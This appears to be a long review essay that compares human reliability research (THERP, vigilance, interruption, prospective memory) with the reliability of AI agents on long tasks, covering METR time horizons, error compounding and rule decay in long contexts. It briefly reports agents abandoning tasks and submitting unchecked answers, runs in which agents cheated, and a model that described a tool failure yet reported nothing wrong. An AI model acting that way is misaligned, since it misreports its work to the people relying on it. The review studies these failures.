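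The metrics are not error rates. The one for consistent outcomes, for example, gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the agent is perfectly consistent. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average about 0.2 over five runs, so low scores need to be compared with that figure. A table of error rates would need p itself, measured for each kind of action rather than for the whole task.

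The variation between runs is striking because the researchers set the models to choose the most likely output each time, wherever the provider allowed it. With that setting, the variation comes from small numerical differences in how the hardware processes each request. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, do not offer this setting, so they ran with their normal randomness. This makes comparisons of consistency between the two kinds of model not quite fair. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

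The good result for tool faults is weaker than it looks because the agent rarely saw a fault. The software introduced one in 20% of calls, but then retried the call for the agent up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so the agent saw a fault in only about 2% of its calls. An agent that made 20 calls would see one in about a third of its runs, so the test mostly measured ordinary performance.

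Rewording had a larger and less even effect. A language model reworded the tasks to imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On τ-bench most recent models lost little accuracy, but on GAIA several lost a lot. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request in τ-bench allows only a few valid sequences of action, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question in GAIA can lead an agent to a different web search. Some of the loss may also come from details the model dropped while rewording. The study used one scaffold for each set of tasks, and another scaffold might give different results.

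### Why a tabled rate would not last

THERP's tables date from 1983 and analysts still use them. Pan and colleagues write that evidence about an AI system expires when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change, and they recommend tying every reported rate to an exact version of the test. The slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found does not make the rates last longer, because their scores mostly describe how steady and predictable an agent is at its current accuracy. The error rate depends on accuracy itself, which kept changing.

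Sensitivity to wording causes a different problem, because an analyst has to know which row of a table applies. Analysts know in advance that time pressure makes operators less reliable, but nobody can predict whether a particular rewording will help or hurt an agent, and the size of the effect depends on both the model and the task. A table could average over many wordings and report the spread, much as THERP reports an error factor, but the result would hold only for the mix of wordings tested.

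Human error rates also vary widely. The rate changed by a factor of 90 in the bypass example, and the predictions in the Halden study may have differed by far more. So an agent's error rate can vary widely with conditions and still be worth tabulating. But the conditions that affect people stay much the same. Inexperience made operators less reliable in 1983 and still does, so an analyst can reuse the multiplier for inexperience even when the starting rate is uncertain. Agents' sensitivity to wording varied between model families, so a new model could require new multipliers as well as a new starting rate.

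However, error rates are much easier to measure for agents than for people. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing a rate below 0.001 takes about 3,000 trials without an error. A developer can run an agent on 3,000 short tasks and repeat them after each update. Repeated runs of one task provide less information than runs of different tasks, so the trials would have to cover many tasks and many ways of asking for them.

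## Timed tasks and how success falls with length

Error-rate tables cover single actions. Testing people and agents on whole tasks of different lengths shows how quickly success falls as the work gets longer. The best-known data of this kind come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its chart of the task lengths that agents can handle is widely quoted, but its figures on how often the skilled people it hired succeeded are much less familiar.

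### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a trading simulation 30 times faster takes about eight hours. A program scores every task.

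Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Kwa and colleagues kept only the successful attempts and used their geometric mean time as the task's length. (A geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does.) Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its results:

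P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls, and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two horizons were 59 minutes and 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1 and about a 20% chance of success on a four-hour task.

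A horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long the agent works. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

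### How often the people succeeded

Humans succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at tasks shorter than a minute, and in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at longer tasks. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because METR dropped any very short task that more than one person had failed.

The revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also reports a time horizon for the human participants. METR had paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task, so it expected a horizon of about eight hours, but the fitted value was about 1.5 hours.

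METR considers this figure artificially low and does not treat it as comparable with the agents' horizons. It paid its contractors bonuses for success and speed, so a person stuck on a long task could expect to earn more by guessing or by giving up and starting another. Some contractors lacked the expertise for the task, or seem to have been interrupted or bored. METR argues that many of these failures have no equivalent in models.

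That argument is weaker for giving up than for boredom, because agents also give up early. When METR staff sorted 32 failed runs by o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, they attributed 16 to premature abandonment, in which the agent stopped partway and submitted a nonsensical or unchecked answer. The cause must be different from the human one, since an agent has no better-paid task waiting.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a blog post, plots fitted curves of success rate against task length for people and GPT-5. People's success rate falls to 50% at 98 minutes and about 22% at 16 hours. GPT-5's falls to 50% at 137 minutes, but its curve is steeper. The curves cross at about 4.5 hours, which the post calls GPT-5's human-relative horizon, the longest task on which it is more reliable than METR's baseliners. The success rates below are calculated from those published points.

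| Task length | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 66% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 17% |

On the same fit, people's 80% horizon is only about eight minutes. Experienced engineers making a real effort seem unlikely to fail one in five eight-minute tasks, so the human curve probably understates their success rate on short tasks as well as long ones.

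The addendum on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, shows how sensitive the crossing point is to the curves' slopes. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 44% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 33% for Opus 4.5 and 32% for people. The post finds the logarithm of the crossing point by dividing the gap between the curves' starting heights by the gap between their slopes, so the result can be very large when the slopes are nearly equal. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max crosses the human curve at 440 minutes and Opus 4.5 at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. According to the post, the second number shouldn't be taken literally, but it does suggest that Opus 4.5 was at least as reliable as METR's baseliners at every length in the suite, although its 50% horizon was only 4 hours 49 minutes.

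A success curve can also be flat because a model fails easy tasks. Opus 4.5 was slightly less reliable on short tasks than earlier models, which made its slope closer to the human one.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* accepts METR's complaint about pay but argues that imperfect human data are still a better basis for comparison than a fixed 50% success rate, which has no known connection to what people can do. Extending the human curve to month-long tasks gives a success rate of about 3%, so requiring 50% of an agent before calling it human-level would set a higher standard than people meet. If better baseliners succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would drop from 444 billion minutes to 36. The forecast date at which models overtake people at every length would move much less, from September to December 2026, but that forecast extrapolates from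 a small number of models.

The reply justifies collecting human success rates, but it doesn't make the ones METR has reliable. Better pay would not address Witkin's further objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR's baseliners are a very small and biased sample.

### Longer tasks are also harder

A task can take longer because it has more steps, because its steps are harder, or because the person has to learn the context first. METR's measure of length combines all three, but it deliberately leaves out work that is longer only because it repeats a task without getting harder. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because 1,000 people could split them. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

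Success can therefore fall along METR's curve because tasks get harder, even if nobody becomes more error-prone as the hours pass. A 22% success rate at 16 hours is a poor guide to success on 16 hours of routine work. The comparison with agents has the same problem, since a task may take a person a long time for reasons that don't make it hard for a model, such as having to look up how a tool works.

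The length of a task also depends on who is timed. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of a code repository to fix the same issues. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files. It took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and agents never completed it in about 30 runs. Agents' results generally matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so METR advises reading "a two-hour task" as one that takes a newcomer two hours.

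Counting only successful attempts distorts the scale further. If only the quickest people finish a hard task, its recorded length is too short. METR expects this bias to be worst for its longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

Agents' success rates can also differ between tasks of equal length. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as being unlike familiar problems or needing real-time coordination. Each extra point went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than expected from the task's length alone.

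### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simpler explanation for the falling curve. It applies the p^N calculation to minutes of human working time instead of steps, with the same chance of failing in each minute:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

In this model, the 50% horizon h is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord takes the model's fit as indirect evidence that errors compound this way and that agents are poor at recovering from them.

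This curve has one free parameter, while METR's has two, and Ord finds that it fits about as well overall, better for some models and worse for others. The two curves differ most on long tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a four-hour task, the half-life model predicts a success rate of about 6%, compared with 20% on METR's curve.

The model also predicts that an 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was a quarter, which Ord considers close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that models' 80% horizons are a quarter to a sixth of their 50% horizons. Random measurement error should put some ratios above a third and some below. Since these are all below, agents' success seems to decline more gradually with task length than a single half-life predicts.

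The human curve departs more clearly from a constant failure rate. With 50% success at 1.5 hours, a constant rate would leave about 6% at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the difference may arise because METR's human data pool many individuals. If half of them had a half-life of 30 minutes and half had one of eight hours, together they would succeed 50% of the time at 1.5 hours and 18% at 12 hours, even though each person followed Ord's model exactly. At 12 hours, nearly all the successes would come from the stronger half. This does not apply to agents, since each has its own curve, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would have the same effect on them. GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and always failed others, which points to such a mixture.

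*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) mostly separates the effect of length from that of step difficulty by making tasks longer without making the steps harder. In one task the agent tracks account balances through a series of operations, and in another it follows a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one. Across 10,664 runs by nine models, the p^N curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, success stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply.

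Other results in the study contradict a constant rate, though that one seems to support Ord. In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. On the chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four steps and 87% of the time at eight. A constant rate would then give about 76% at 16 steps, but the model succeeded 13% of the time. The reported rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs per condition, but the drop at 16 steps is too large to be chance.

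Mittal also tested whether the number of steps or the length of the text causes the decline. One version of each tracking task shortened the context by carrying forward a summary of the state, and success fell faster than in the ordinary version. Another version delivered every operation in a single message, and success fell at about the same rate as in the ordinary version. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the text.

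The experiment is less decisive than that because shortening the context also removed the agent's own earlier work, so the result may show only that losing information hurts performance. A cleaner test would add irrelevant text while keeping the steps the same. The tasks are also artificial, and the models, which include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are small or old by 2026 standards. Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks do not follow from the formula either. A per-step reliability of 0.61 gives 2% success over eight steps, but Mittal's figure is 42%.

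These results suggest that a half-life is a fair first approximation for one agent on one kind of task, but failures can become more likely as errors accumulate. Agents' ability to recover from errors is also changing. In METR's samples of failed runs, repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from 2023 and 2 of 32 by o1.

### More time on the same task

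METR's curves compare success on tasks of different lengths. RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems that METR published in 2024, instead varies the time allowed for the same task. In one problem, the participant makes a training script run as fast as possible. Scores are continuous, so extra time can always help. The best agents outscored human experts when both had two hours, but the experts pulled ahead when both had more time.

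People evidently made better use of additional hours than the agents did, which fits with people learning from failed attempts and repairing earlier work. But the experts had AI tools, so their scores may overstate what people can do without them.

METR later added these problems to its horizon suite as eight-hour tasks, with a pass mark equal to the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. In early 2025 agents usually scored below that mark and received no credit for partial progress. By February 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which implies better than even odds on a typical eight-hour task. Experts therefore probably no longer lead at eight hours, although this is a prediction from the whole suite, not the result of a new comparison on equal budgets.

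### Where horizons stand in late 2026

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, and METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent solves and longer ones that it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few remaining tasks could set an upper limit. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. With few tasks of that length, a handful of scoring decisions can also move the estimate, including how reviewers treat runs in which the agent cheated.

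METR released a new version on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The Newsroom America and Faisal accounts are both second-hand.

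Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations they designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of work can't be checked automatically, and most jobs include a good deal of it. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than the chart suggests. He cites OpenAI's figures for its internal tasks, on which the 80% horizon grew far less between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

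### Whether human success falls more slowly

In METR's pooled human data, success falls more slowly with task length than it does for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and about as slowly as it does for Opus 4.5. This does not establish that a typical person's success falls more slowly than an agent's, because the human data have biases in both directions.

Pay probably makes the human curve too steep, since people had most reason to abandon the longest tasks. Tiredness may do the same, as the experiments on time on task suggest. But pooling strong and weak performers makes the curve too flat, as do careless failures on short tasks, which lower its left end. METR's choice of tasks also favours people, because it kept only tasks that at least one person had completed, whereas some may be impossible for a given agent.

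A slower decline is plausible because people repair their work, but the evidence for it is weak. A better study would have the same people attempt several tasks at each length, so that researchers could fit a curve for each person. It would pay them as much per hour for long tasks as for short ones, and count abandoned attempts separately from wrong answers. It would also include tasks like Mittal's, where length increases but the difficulty of each step does not.

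Researchers could use existing recordings to start studying error repair. METR recorded its baseliners' screens and voices to prevent cheating, and its staff have annotated 50 of the recordings for how people spent their time. Annotating the same recordings for errors, and for how long each lasted before the person fixed it, would produce human figures to compare with the agents' logs.

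## Experiments on time on task and long agent runs

METR's longer tasks are also harder, so its data can't show whether people make more errors the longer they work. Psychologists test this by keeping the task the same and measuring how performance changes over time.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He imitated the radar screen with a thin line that moved in regular steps, like the hand of a clock. Observers watched it for two hours and had to report the occasional jump of two steps at once. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement.

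*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, summarizes Mackworth's findings on remedies for the decline in vigilance. A half-hour break or a telephone call during the watch reduced or removed the decline, as did feedback on performance. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

### Three reasons for missing a signal

A count of missed signals doesn't show why people missed them. Signal detection theory, which researchers began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, also uses false alarms, which are reports of signals that weren't there. The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence, and that signals give more on average than other events, though the amounts overlap. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a cut-off called the criterion.

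Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average signal and the average non-signal, in standard deviations. If z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

and the cut-off lies −z(false-alarm rate) above the average non-signal.

Suppose 100 cracked bottles and 1,000 sound ones pass an inspector every half hour. She catches 84 of the cracked bottles in the first half hour and 69 in the second. Three changes could explain the drop.

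| Period | Cracked bottles caught | Sound bottles rejected | d′ | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half hour | 84 | 23 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Second, with a stricter criterion | 69 | 6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Second, with lower sensitivity | 69 | 23 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Second, with inattention | 69 | 19 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

If an inspector checking bottles for cracks adopts a stricter criterion, she sees the cracks as well as before but wants to be surer before she rejects a bottle. If her sensitivity drops, the cracks look fainter to her. If her attention lapses, she judges the bottles she looks at as before but doesn't look at 18% of them, so she catches fewer cracked bottles and wrongly rejects fewer sound ones.

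Her inattention appears in the formulas as a loss of sensitivity and a slightly stricter criterion, although neither changed while she was looking. The difference between 19 and 23 rejected bottles is also small enough to be chance. Klein and Feltmate point out that periods without any response are generally hard to tell apart from a mixture of changes in sensitivity and criterion.

### The dispute over sensitivity

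Two 1963 studies disagreed about whether observers become less sensitive to signals during a watch. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory asked observers how confident they were in each report, and concluded that observers became stricter about what they reported while their sensitivity stayed the same. Klein and Feltmate find it ironic that detections did not fall in this study. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had observers watch a clock hand that moved continuously and sometimes paused briefly. They found that sensitivity fell, even when observers had to choose between alternatives, a method in which their strictness doesn't matter.

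The two tasks also differed in pace. Jane Mackworth and Taylor's observers responded every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less. In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard. He tested this with groups who listened to sounds for 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms fell in every group, but sensitivity fell only in the group that heard 30 tones a minute and had to notice slightly louder ones.

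See and colleagues (1995) then pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority, with an average effect size of 0.71. In seven conditions with slow events and no need to remember a standard for comparison, where Parasuraman's rule predicts no loss, the average was 0.91. See and colleagues concluded that observers lose sensitivity in many kinds of task.

Thomson and colleagues challenged the measurements behind such results in 2016. In many vigilance tasks, people make almost no false alarms. If the inspector rejected no sound bottles in the first half hour, she couldn't reject fewer in the second. A stricter criterion would then lower only her hits, so her calculated sensitivity would fall even though her actual sensitivity hadn't changed.

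To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to spot words for four-legged animals, and gave one group extra words for other animals, which are easy to mistake for targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they analyzed all the words together. When they compared the targets only with the other animal words, sensitivity no longer fell, but people's criterion for responding still became stricter. Fraulini and colleagues replied that this critique leaves out large parts of the literature.

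Newer studies vary the strength of the signal and fit a curve to the detection rate. Someone who isn't paying attention misses even strong signals, so the curve can separate inattention from the other two causes. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found a stricter criterion, more lapses of attention and lower sensitivity. When other researchers applied the method to a large earlier data set, lapses explained what had looked like a loss of sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a 2026 paper by McCarley and colleagues that reports changes in bias, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity.

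The evidence now favours a stricter criterion and inattention as the main causes. Klein and Feltmate still think sensitivity may fall in some tasks, and they recommend repeating the older comparisons with methods that avoid the false-alarm problem.

It is also unclear why people become stricter or stop attending. One old explanation is that observers expect too many signals at first and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe newer experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance, which is hard to explain if people have a fixed mental capacity that runs out. Mackworth's urging had no effect, perhaps because telling people to try harder doesn't give them a reason to.

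### What changes during an agent's run

A model doesn't tire, so any comparison with human vigilance has to start with the growing text in its context. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, used a prediction from vigilance research to study how three small models respond to rare tool failures. Mao took the research "as a source of hypothesis only, not as a claim of mechanism", because the decline in human vigilance depends on attention and physiology, which have no obvious counterpart in a model that keeps no state between calls.

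Longer contexts make models less accurate on at least some tasks. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, reviews work showing that irrelevant sentences lower accuracy, and cites a 2025 result by Du and colleagues that length alone lowers it, even when the added text is blank space. Mittal, by contrast, attributed the decline to the number of steps, not the length of the text.

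A full context window does not seem to be the main reason long agent runs fail. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents operate a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each job was simple, but a run could use more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Every model had some runs that derailed, in which agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got caught in long digressions from which they rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between these failures and when the context window filled up. However, a misreading can still do damage while it remains in the context, even if the window is far from full.

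In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) propose a direct measure of decline called the Fatigue Index. It combines three measurements taken inside a model as it writes: how much weight it gives to the original prompt, how far its internal state has moved since the end of the prompt, and whether its uncertainty about the next token is unusually high or low. They tested nine open models on question-answering tasks. The models had 1 to 13 billion parameters, small by current standards.

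The index detected repetitive text well, ranking a highly repetitive answer above a less repetitive one about 98% of the time, but uncertainty alone did so 95% of the time. Attention to the prompt, which has the largest weight in the index, did so only 31% of the time, which is below chance. Marwah and colleagues keep the large weight because they regard attention as closest to instruction following, which this test doesn't measure.

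The experiments don't support a literal reading of "fatigue", which Marwah and colleagues describe as an analogy. Answers were at most 120 tokens long, roughly a short paragraph, and in the main model the index rose sharply within the first five tokens, so whatever it measures starts well before a run gets long. Marwah and colleagues have not tested the index on tool use, factual errors or ignored instructions.

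### Prohibitions and requirements

Rule-following is a closer parallel to a long watch, because an agent may have to obey the same rule hundreds of times. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in scripted sessions in which they helped debug a web application. On turn 2, the model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the script asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against the rules.

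Gamage reports results for individual rules from four models, with a significant difference between prohibitions and requirements in three of them. The table shows how often each model followed the rules at turns 5 and 25, over 30 sessions each.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% |
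| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% | 100% → 100% |

The study's title claims more than these figures support. Most of the decline comes from the rule against bullet points. The other three prohibitions, on headings, the first person and the word "however", were still followed at least 87% of the time at turn 25. Some requirements were followed unreliably from the start, and Nemotron followed them better later. At turn 25, Qwen followed the three requirements 78% of the time on average and the five prohibitions 79% of the time.

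Even so, compliance with the ban on bullet points falls sharply in Mistral and Qwen. Gamage attributes this to the rules losing influence as other text accumulates after them. A requirement can survive because each reply that meets it gives the model an example to copy, whereas obeying a prohibition provides no such example. Violations can also be copied, since a bullet point used on turn 10 is still in the model's context on turn 16. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these effects, and that longer replies offer more opportunities to break a formatting rule.

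Gamage also added 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, to some sessions. At turn 5 this lowered Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50%, but by turn 25 compliance was 20% with or without the descriptions. To separate the effects of length and content, Gamage replaced the descriptions in other sessions with neutral ones of similar length. Content accounted for most or all of the effect, but Gamage ran this test on only two models, neither of which was among the three that showed the difference between kinds of rule. Across all the models, the number of tokens predicted failure and the number of turns did not, which is the opposite of Mittal's conclusion.

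The experiment counts the times a model used bullet points when it shouldn't have, but not the times it avoided them when they were allowed. Signal detection analysis requires both counts to tell whether the model has become worse at distinguishing the two situations or more likely to use bullet points in both.

### Misses and false alarms over 400 steps

Serval counted both kinds of error in an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small model running without written reasoning. The model processed a ledger of 400 records, one per step. For each record it had to write a running count, add two numbers and copy a code, or flag the record as a duplicate if the code had appeared before. Serval repeated the task 20 times on each of two machines.

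The count was never wrong in 16,000 steps across the two machines. Duplicate detection got worse, but the miss rate did not rise for duplicates of constant difficulty. When the earlier copy was 5 or 40 steps back, the model on the first machine missed 7 of 120 duplicates before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. False alarms, where the model flagged a new code as a duplicate, rose from 1 in 3,860 to 39 in 3,740. Results on the second machine were similar.

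Applying the formulas to the first machine's counts gives a d′ of about 5.0 before step 200 and 4.1 after it. The cut-off falls from about 3.5 to 2.3. The early figures are rough because they depend on a single false alarm. Still, the model seems to have needed less evidence to report a duplicate later in the run, whereas people on a long watch usually come to need more evidence to report a signal.

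Something other than time may explain the change. At later steps, a new code could be confused with many more old ones. Duplicates were also nearly twice as common after step 200. When Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) made targets more frequent in a vigilance task, people had more hits and more false alarms. Serval cautions that the design doesn't separate elapsed steps, context length and the number of codes to remember.

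Mao's study includes a small example of the opposite tendency, in which a model described a problem but didn't report it as one. After a tool returned an invalid result, Mao asked the model to explain the result but didn't mention that anything had failed. In two of three cases, Qwen3-8B described the discrepancy correctly and then concluded that nothing unusual had happened. Llama 3.1 8B called the result anomalous in two of three cases and hedged in the third. When Mao told the models that a failure had occurred, they all recognized it every time. In a person, describing a problem without reporting it would look like a strict criterion, since the information was available. Three cases per model are too few to conclude more, and Mao did not fit a signal detection model.

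### Fresh starts, feedback and reminders

For a model, the nearest equivalent to a watchkeeper's break is to clear the context and start again. Neither Gamage nor Serval tested this partway through a run, but Serval's results suggest why it might help. In one experiment, Serval replaced the running count in the model's earlier reply with a number that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. Clearing the context would remove such an error, but also details the agent may still need.

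Feedback has a closer equivalent in agent runs. In the experiment with the altered count, Serval repeated a line before each new record that gave the last correct count. The model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. Serval then inserted irrelevant text before every record, which had earlier made the count fail in every 400-step run. The next table shows the results over 200 steps.

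| Text inserted before each record | Runs with a wrong count |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text only | 15 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral line of the same length as the reminder | 19 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and the last correct count | 0 of 20 |

Giving the correct count only once, after the first error, was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs in which the model made an error, five never recovered, four recovered and stayed correct, and four recovered and then failed again. The other two recovered only briefly or ended too soon to judge. Feedback to human observers also differs from these reminders, because it tells them how well they did and leaves them to find the next signal themselves, while Serval's line gave the model most of the answer.

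Repeating the instructions is a less promising remedy. Gamage recommends restating the rules every few turns but reports no test of it. When Serval repeated the ledger's rules before every record, all eight runs on one machine contained a duplicate-detection error within 25 steps, and six of them also got the count wrong. Without the repetition, no run contained a duplicate-detection error in those steps. Listing the codes already seen reduced duplicate errors but broke the count in all 20 runs. These results come from one small model on an artificial task, and larger models in the same family made far fewer duplicate errors. Still, they suggest that developers should test how any text they add to an agent's context affects the whole task, not only the part it is meant to help.

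The reminder that worked also needs a reliable source. Serval calculated the correct count outside the model, and in a real system an ordinary program could track a count, a budget or a list of finished steps. Reminders are harder to supply for things no program can check, such as whether the agent is still pursuing the right goal.

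## Experiments on interruption, delayed intentions and handoffs

A watchkeeper stays with one task, but in most long jobs people stop to deal with something else and come back, put off a step until the right moment, or pass the work to a colleague. Agents face similar situations when a new request arrives partway through a task, when an instruction applies only later, and when the scaffold compacts the context or a new session takes over.

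### Losing one's place

Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton published an influential theory of interruption, called memory for goals, in 2002. In this theory every goal has a level of activation, meaning how easily it comes to mind, and the most active goal directs what a person does next. Using a goal raises its activation, and time lowers it. In the simplest form, leaving out a constant,

activation = ln(n / √T)

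where n is the number of times the person has used the goal and T is its age. Suppose the man feeding the cat thinks of the tablet four times in the first four seconds, so that n/√T is 2. If the phone then occupies him for 12 seconds, the ratio falls to 1, while the goal of answering the caller is new and in constant use.

The suspended goal is weaker but still in memory, so a cue can bring it back. If the white box is standing open beside the bowl when the man hangs up, it may remind him. If he had already put it away, the kitchen would look the same whether or not he had given the cat its tablet. The theory also predicts that a few seconds' warning helps, because the person can rehearse the goal or choose a cue before turning away. Researchers often measure the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the first action back on the task. It measures how long a person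 took to find a goal, but not whether it was the right one.

In a 2014 study of errors by Altmann, Trafton and David Hambrick, participants repeated a fixed sequence of steps, each with its own rule, and nothing on the screen showed which step came next. Interruptions of only a few seconds made people more likely to skip or repeat a step when they returned. They still performed the step they chose about as accurately as usual, so the interruptions seem to have made them lose their place without reducing their general concentration.

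Such errors also happen in hospitals. In *Remembrance of Things Future*, the NASA scientist Key Dismukes describes a technician who was about to add the last ingredient, sodium chloride, to an intravenous bag when a colleague called for help. He came back a few minutes later and left it out, and the patient's sodium fell dangerously low. In 2010, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues reported that nurses they observed giving drugs in two Australian hospitals made more errors as interruptions increased. Busy wards and complicated patients may produce both interruptions and errors, so the observations alone can't show that one causes the other, but the laboratory result makes a causal link more plausible.

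### Remembering to act later

Prospective memory is remembering to carry out an intention later without being prompted by someone else. Dismukes counts resuming an interrupted task as one form of it. He describes an airline crew who found a mechanical fault while taxiing and went back to have it fixed. They had set the wing flaps on the first trip to the runway but not on the second. The warning system also failed, and the crash killed everyone on board. *When We Forget to Remember*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of a review by Dismukes, reports that interruptions during preflight tasks contributed to several airline disasters. The pilots went on to the next task without realizing they had left one unfinished.

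Most laboratory studies of delayed intentions use a method that Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel introduced in 1990. Participants do a continuous task, such as rating how pleasant words are, and must also press a special key whenever they see a particular word, such as "dog". Many sometimes fail to press it because they don't think of the instruction at the right moment, though afterwards they can easily say what they were supposed to do and when.

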